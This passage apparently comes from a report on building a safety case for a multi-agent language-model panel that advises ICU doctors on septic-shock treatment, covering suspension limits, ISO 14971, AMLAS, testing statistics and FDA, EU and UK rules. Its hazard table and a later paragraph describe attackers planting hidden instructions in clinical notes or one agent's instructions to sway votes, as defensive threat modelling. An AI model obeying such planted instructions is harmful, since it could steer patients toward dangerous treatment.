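The test set also needs some new cases each time, because developers may gradually tune the system to the old ones. If an outside company hosts the model, the hospital should insist on a fixed version and run a few standard cases every day to detect unannounced changes.

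Boussina and colleagues improved their system during the trial as reviewers found errors. This was reasonable because people checked every case. In a trial of treatment advice, changing the system partway through would mix the results of several versions, so researchers should analyze each version separately.

#### When to suspend the panel

Before release, the hospital should set limits for suspending the panel and name someone on every shift who can turn it off. Suppose testing found that 2% of recommendations were harmful. Physicians could then review a random sample of 100 recommendations each week, which would take about three hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. The hospital would suspend the panel if they found six or more harmful recommendations.

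If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of reaching the limit of six in a given week is 1.5%, or about one false alarm every 15 months. If the rate rises to 8%, the chance is 82% in the first week and 97% within two weeks. A rise to 4% would take much longer to detect, so the hospital should also track the total over several weeks.

Some events should trigger suspension without waiting for a weekly count, such as serious harm to a patient after a doctor followed the panel's advice, or a recommendation based on another patient's record. Other changes call for an investigation first. For instance, a jump in vote failures from 5% to 12% leaves more doctors without advice but doesn't necessarily mean the remaining advice is worse.

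During a suspension, doctors treat patients without the panel, which can keep running silently so that the team can find the fault. The panel should return to use only after the team has fixed the fault and the new version has passed the same tests as any other change.

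## Writing the safety case

After running these tests, a hospital has to decide whether the dozens of results justify using the panel on patients. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Readers who disagree with the conclusion should be able to point to the step they reject.

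### Claims, arguments, evidence and rebuttals

A safety case has four main ingredients:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the panel never displays advice based on a blood pressure more than five minutes old".
- Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as a test result, a log or an expert's judgment.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
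- A rebuttal is a reason to doubt the claim despite the evidence.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished similar parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a book about how people justify conclusions outside formal logic. Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, so that they had to show why it was safe, not just follow a list of rules. Manufacturers must also include a safety case when they ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a new infusion pump, according to *ASCE in the medical sector*, a brochure from Adelard, which sells safety-case software.

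Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle points to evidence. Other shapes hold the context and the assumptions. A diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished, so missing evidence is easy to see. Version 3 of the GSN standard (2021) also has a notation for challenges to a claim. Using GSN correctly does not guarantee that the argument is sound.

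For the claim about blood pressure readings, the argument is that the software checks each reading's time stamp before the agents run and again before the advice appears. As evidence, suppose engineers delayed the readings in 500 test runs and the software withheld the advice every time. A nurse then offers the rebuttal that an old reading will look new if a bedside monitor's clock runs ten minutes fast. The 500 runs didn't test for this, because all the delayed readings had correct time stamps. The hospital can add a check of the monitors' clocks and test it, or weaken the claim. Either way, the rebuttal stays in the document so the next reviewer can judge the hospital's response.

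### Turning hazards into requirements

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, judges the risk that remains, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use. Manufacturers have to set and defend their own acceptable level of risk because the standard doesn't specify one.

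The guidance in ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a blood pressure reading is too old in 1 in 50 cases, and 1 in 20 of those cases would end in harm. The probability of harm is then 1 in 1,000. A time-stamp check that catches nine out of ten old readings reduces it to 1 in 10,000.

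ISO 14971 also ranks risk controls. Manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. For the septic-shock panel, leaving large fluid doses off the list of options is a design change, and blocking advice based on old data is a protective measure. An on-screen reminder to doctors that the panel can be wrong is the easiest control to add, but it is a warning and so belongs in the weakest category.

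AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021, applies safety cases to machine learning. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces one part of the argument. In the requirements stage, for example, "don't overload the patient with fluid" might become "recommend fluid for a patient with heart failure only if a test in the record shows that her heart can pump it".

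Festor and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They defined four hazards in the choice of fluids and blood-pressure drugs and looked for them in the decisions of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system. On old ICU records, the system made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors for three of the four hazards. They then retrained it with penalties for such decisions, which made it safer still.

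Developers of a language-model panel usually can't fully complete the data and training stages of AMLAS, because another company trained the model. They don't know exactly what text it learned from and can't rule out that the text included their test cases. The best substitute is to treat the model as a bought component of unknown quality, test the whole panel on local cases that no model could have seen, and put the safety limits in ordinary software outside the model.

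### A safety case for the septic-shock panel

The main claim for the five-agent panel might read: "Version 1.0 of the panel is acceptably safe for advising an intensivist at the bedside in this hospital's ICU on the next hour's treatment for an adult in septic shock whose norepinephrine dose is rising." This claim doesn't cover use by a junior doctor alone at night, use in another hospital, or advice on the choice of antibiotic, any of which would need a separate argument.

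"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition that people can check. In this example, it means that physicians grade fewer than 2% of the displayed recommendations as harmful, that intensivists choose harmful treatments no more often with the panel than without it, and that patients don't wait longer for treatment. A limit of zero would be too strict, since doctors make harmful choices too. The comparison with unaided intensivists matters most, because a panel could meet the 2% limit and still lead good doctors to make more harmful choices.

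The argument follows a recommendation from the patient's record to the bedside. It rests on five smaller claims:

1. The agents receive a current and correct record.
2. The panel displays harmful advice in fewer than 2% of cases.
3. If the panel has no recommendation, the intensivist finds out in time to act.
4. The intensivist notices and rejects enough of the harmful advice that patients are no worse off.
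5. If any of these stops being true, the hospital notices and turns the panel off.

The hazard table then lists the ways in which these claims could fail.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | Require four matching initial ballots that the final vote still supports; check claimed test results against the record | Physicians' grades of recommendations on local cases; runs with planted false claims | Harmful advice in 2% of cases or more |
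| Wrong unanimous vote | Dose and fluid limits that no vote can override | Error rate among unanimous local cases, overall and by type of patient | A group, such as patients with heart failure, for whom unanimous advice is often wrong |
| Vote failure that delays treatment | A short time limit, then a clear "no recommendation" message | Response times, including the slowest; a simulation that measures time to treatment | Doctors who keep waiting for the panel |
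| Stale data | Time-stamp checks before the run and before display | Tests with late and missing readings; logs from silent running | Old readings with new time stamps |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Remove race from every agent's input; review errors by group | Paired runs that change only the patient's stated race or sex; harmful advice by group | Changes that mostly go in one direction, or measurements that are less accurate in one group |
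| Compromised agent or source | Separate first votes; a fixed list of approved sources; no power to place orders | Attacks planted in notes, retrieved texts and one agent's instructions | One altered source that moves several votes |
| Clinician over-reliance | Record the intensivist's plan before showing the advice; display the initial vote and the strongest objection | A simulation with obvious and subtle harmful advice, and a comparison group without the panel | More harmful choices with the panel than without it |

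Voting protects against only some of these hazards. Suppose an attacker controls one of the five agents. Under the rule requiring four matching initial ballots, that agent can change the outcome only when exactly three of the other four agree. It can join them to produce a recommendation or oppose them to block one. It can't get a harmful treatment through the initial vote unless three uncompromised agents also support it. But if the attacker hides an instruction in a clinical note that all five agents read, all five votes may change, and the result will look like unanimous agreement.

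The paired runs in the table show whether a word such as "Black" changes the advice, but not whether the measurements are equally accurate for all patients. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are more likely to overestimate it in patients with darker skin. A panel that ignored race would still receive misleading readings for those patients. The hospital should therefore compare oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured in blood samples in each group before it claims equal treatment.

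The controls can also create new hazards. Asking the intensivist for a plan before showing the panel's advice reduces the advice's influence but takes time, so in an emergency the intensivist should be able to enter the plan with a single tap. Requiring four matching ballots leaves more intensivists without a recommendation. The safety case should describe how each control affects the other hazards, because a team that tests the controls one at a time can miss these effects.

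### How much testing a rare-harm claim needs

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the panel gives harmful advice in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Suppose also, for this calculation, that testing finds no harmful advice. Agents in real tests, such as those in *RealICU*, gave harmful recommendations far more often.

If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful event in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

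(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If no harmful events occur in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n, where 3 is a rounding of −ln(0.05) = 2.996. With 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean cases. If one harmful event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4,700 cases.

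#### Several cases from the same patient

Cases from one patient aren't independent. If the panel handles a patient safely at 10:00, it will probably do so at 10:30 as well, so the second case adds less information. The standard correction has the same form as the earlier formula for effective votes:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the average number of cases per patient and r is the correlation between cases from the same patient. *RealICU* has 930 physician-labeled windows from 94 patients, or 9.9 per patient. With a correlation of 0.1, the windows count as 930 / (1 + 8.9 × 0.1), or about 492 independent cases. The upper bound rises from 0.32% to 0.61%.

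| Test set, assuming no harmful events | Cases | Patients | Effective cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician-labeled windows, ignoring clustering | 930 | 94 | 930 | 0.32% |
| Physician-labeled windows, r = 0.1 | 930 | 94 | 492 | 0.61% |
| Machine-labeled windows, r = 0.1 | 11,862 | 94 | 877 | 0.34% |
| One case per patient | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Labeling nearly 13 times as many windows from the same patients less than doubles the effective number of cases. At this correlation, each patient counts as at most 1 / 0.1 = 10 independent cases, so 94 patients count as at most 940. More labeling can't bring the bound below 0.32%, so the hospital needs more patients to support a claim of 0.1%.

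The correlation is a guess, because a test without harmful events contains no information about whether such events cluster in the same patients. If the correlation were 0.5, the 930 windows would count as only 171 cases, and the bound would be 1.8%. The most cautious choice is to count each patient once, which gives 3/94, or 3.2%. A safety case should include the bound for several correlations.

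#### Where 3,000 cases could come from

A hospital that treats 200 patients with septic shock a year would need 15 years to collect 3,000 independent cases. Fifteen such hospitals could do it in one year, but cases from the same hospital may be correlated. If the model is updated during collection, the count could have to restart. Testing the system on old records is faster, but it is useful only if those patients resemble current ones.

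Claims about patient subgroups need even more cases. If 15% of patients have kidney failure, 3,000 cases include 450 of these patients, and the bound for that group is 0.67%.

Counting on the doctor to reject harmful advice appears to reduce the number of tests needed, because such advice affects treatment only if the panel gives it and the doctor follows it. Suppose the panel gives no harmful advice in 300 cases, which puts an upper bound of 1% on how often it does so. Suppose also that doctors in a simulation reject all of 30 harmful recommendations, which puts an upper bound of 10% on how often they follow one. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.1% after only 330 tests.

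Multiplying the panel's error rate by the rate at which doctors miss errors gives weaker evidence of safety than it seems to. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians let 17% of the unsafe recommendations through, even though those were gross errors. The multiplication also assumes that doctors would catch the panel's actual errors as often as they caught the simulated ones. They may catch far fewer, because the panel and the doctor can miss the same subtle fact. If each rate has its own 95% confidence bound, both bounds hold together with only about 90% confidence.

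A more modest claim is therefore better for a single hospital. To support the claim that fewer than 1% of recommendations are harmful, the hospital needs about 300 cases from different patients, none with a harmful recommendation. It can lower the 1% limit as monitoring adds more such cases.

### The rules in late 2026

#### United States

FDA regulates the panel only if it counts as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing, explains:

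- The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as repeated measurements from a monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It gives a health professional recommendations or options, not a specific directive.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The septic-shock panel would probably fail at least two of these criteria. It names one treatment although several are defensible, so FDA would probably treat its output as a directive. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, but only if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the remaining criteria. A ranked list would fix this problem, but clinicians would still lack time to review the advice. In its guidance of January 29, 2026,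 FDA classifies software that advises on starting a drug in a suspected stroke as a device, partly because the decision is time-critical. Vasopressor advice in shock is very similar. The panel may also fail the rule on patterns, since FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern.

Software for less urgent ICU decisions may fall outside medical device law. At the briefing, FDA officials said that use in acute or intensive care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that a language model can meet the review criterion if doctors can actually check the basis for its advice. The guidance's examples of software that may be exempt include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. A panel of agents that prepared overnight care plans could be designed similarly. The doctor would need the relevant facts,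 the guideline and a list of missing data, without having to read the agents' whole discussion. A count of the agents' votes wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't give a medical reason for the advice.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical. FDA is cautious about such decisions because it believes automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency cites only one article, from 2004, on aerospace systems. The criticism of the citation is fair. The newer experiments described earlier do show automation bias in doctors, though the evidence on time pressure is mixed. FDA's caution is still reasonable, because a doctor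 with one minute to decide can't check five agents' reasoning.

If the panel is a device, the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and effective, but FDA hasn't settled what that takes for generative AI. On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), a discussion paper with comments due by October 19. FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

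FDA's discussion paper proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares these with probability and severity in ISO 14971. The match is loose, since a closely supervised panel can still be wrong often. Vasopressor advice would rank high on consequences. It would also rank above purely informational software on how strongly it directs action, because it points to a specific action. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would require.

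Manufacturers would first run benchmarks on the finished product, then confirm the results clinically, using anything from old patient data or silent running to a prospective study. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for the benchmarks, including repeated runs, reworded inputs, subgroups, false confidence and hidden malicious instructions. None is specific to voting, so the developer of a panel would have to add tests for vote failures and false agreement.

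FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favors this, because testing before release covers only one version and one group of patients. The rare-harm calculation supports part of the argument, because only wide use can produce many thousands of cases. But when a decision can kill within hours, monitoring finds the harm only after patients have suffered it. Lenz adds that FDA has been reluctant to accept this exchange in practice, although earlier guidance allowed it.

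#### European Union

In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Rule 11 of the MDR puts this software in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The septic-shock panel fits the class III description. The manufacturer needs a risk-management file, a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the device after release, and an independent organization called a notified body has to assess the device. Class III devices normally also need a clinical investigation on patients.

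The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need assessment by a notified body. These requirements include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but they don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2, 2028, for those in regulated products. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that the 2028 date covers most AI-enabled medical devices.

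Even that date may not matter for medical devices, because a separate proposal to revise the MDR would exempt them from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. This would reopen a question from the negotiations, when the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each sector but the Council's preference for parallel duties prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Parliament is expected to vote on its position on the proposal in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. Until the law changes, a developer should plan for both sets of rules, which require much of the same evidence.

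#### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the panel would fall under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. In England, two National Health Service standards also explicitly require a safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organizations that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

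A manufacturer has to manage clinical risks throughout development, keep safety records and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to submit a risk-management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring. The hospital then has to do its own assessment, because the manufacturer doesn't know how quickly the ICU's monitors send data or who is on duty at night.

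The legal force of the standards is changing. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes them as legally required for developers. NHS England's review more precisely says that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Powers that came into force in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a strict duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, and future versions will probably use them.

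The standards also predate language models. Focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 identified AI governance and interactions between complex systems as gaps. A consultation on revising both standards closed on September 11, 2026. The consultancy 8fold Governance wants the new versions to follow ISO 14971, which DCB0129 was based on, because manufacturers now do much of the same work twice. In the meantime, a hospital can use DCB0160 for the overall process and add the panel's hazards, such as a unanimous but wrong vote, to its hazard log.

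#### Who answers for the system

In all three places, the manufacturer is responsible for the finished product, even if another company supplies the language model. The FDA is considering letting model developers file confidential information that device makers could refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness. The maker of a panel therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes.

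The hospital is responsible for how it uses the panel. DCB0160 makes this explicit, and the AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee them and monitor their operation. A hospital that builds its own panel from a commercial model also takes on the manufacturer's duties. In England, it would have to apply DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers, as well as DCB0160. The MDR relaxes some rules for devices that hospitals make for their own use, but only under certain conditions, such as when no equivalent product is on the market.

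Doctors' responsibility is the most contested. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that US provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Whether a doctor who follows bad advice is negligent depends on each country's courts and on what a competent colleague would have done, and device rules don't settle it.

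A safety case shouldn't count the doctor's legal responsibility as a control, because being liable doesn't help anyone spot an error in one minute. The US FDA treats software that gives urgent advice as a device because the doctor may not have time to review the advice. A manufacturer therefore can't argue that the doctor's review makes the advice safe unless it has tested that review under realistic time pressure.

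### Objections to safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. The people involved had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

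A hospital could easily repeat this by copying a supplier's hazard log, changing the name of the ward and filing it. Language models make the problem worse because they can write a long and plausible safety case in minutes. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. For the panel, the ICU's own doctors and nurses should therefore write the hazard table. Every row should name a person and a test result, and someone on the ward should be able to explain it, since otherwise it isn't controlling the hazard.

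Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. By the time a hospital writes the case, it may have signed a contract and announced the project. In that case, the document only justifies a decision the hospital has already made. Leveson argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

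Her point about bias is right, but it applies to any report written by people who want approval, including a list of test results. A safety case at least has a place for counterarguments. To make the bias less harmful, the hospital can write down before testing which results would defeat each claim, as in the last column of the hazard table. It can also pay an independent team to attack the argument, and give the clinical safety officer the power to stop the release. These measures don't work if the same manager is responsible for both the launch date and the safety officer's job.

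There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, partly because organizations usually adopt them along with other reforms. A hospital can at least test its own reviewers by removing a piece of evidence from a copy of the safety case, inserting a wrong denominator elsewhere, and checking whether they notice both changes. If no safety case has ever delayed, narrowed or stopped a project at the hospital, its reviews are probably a formality.
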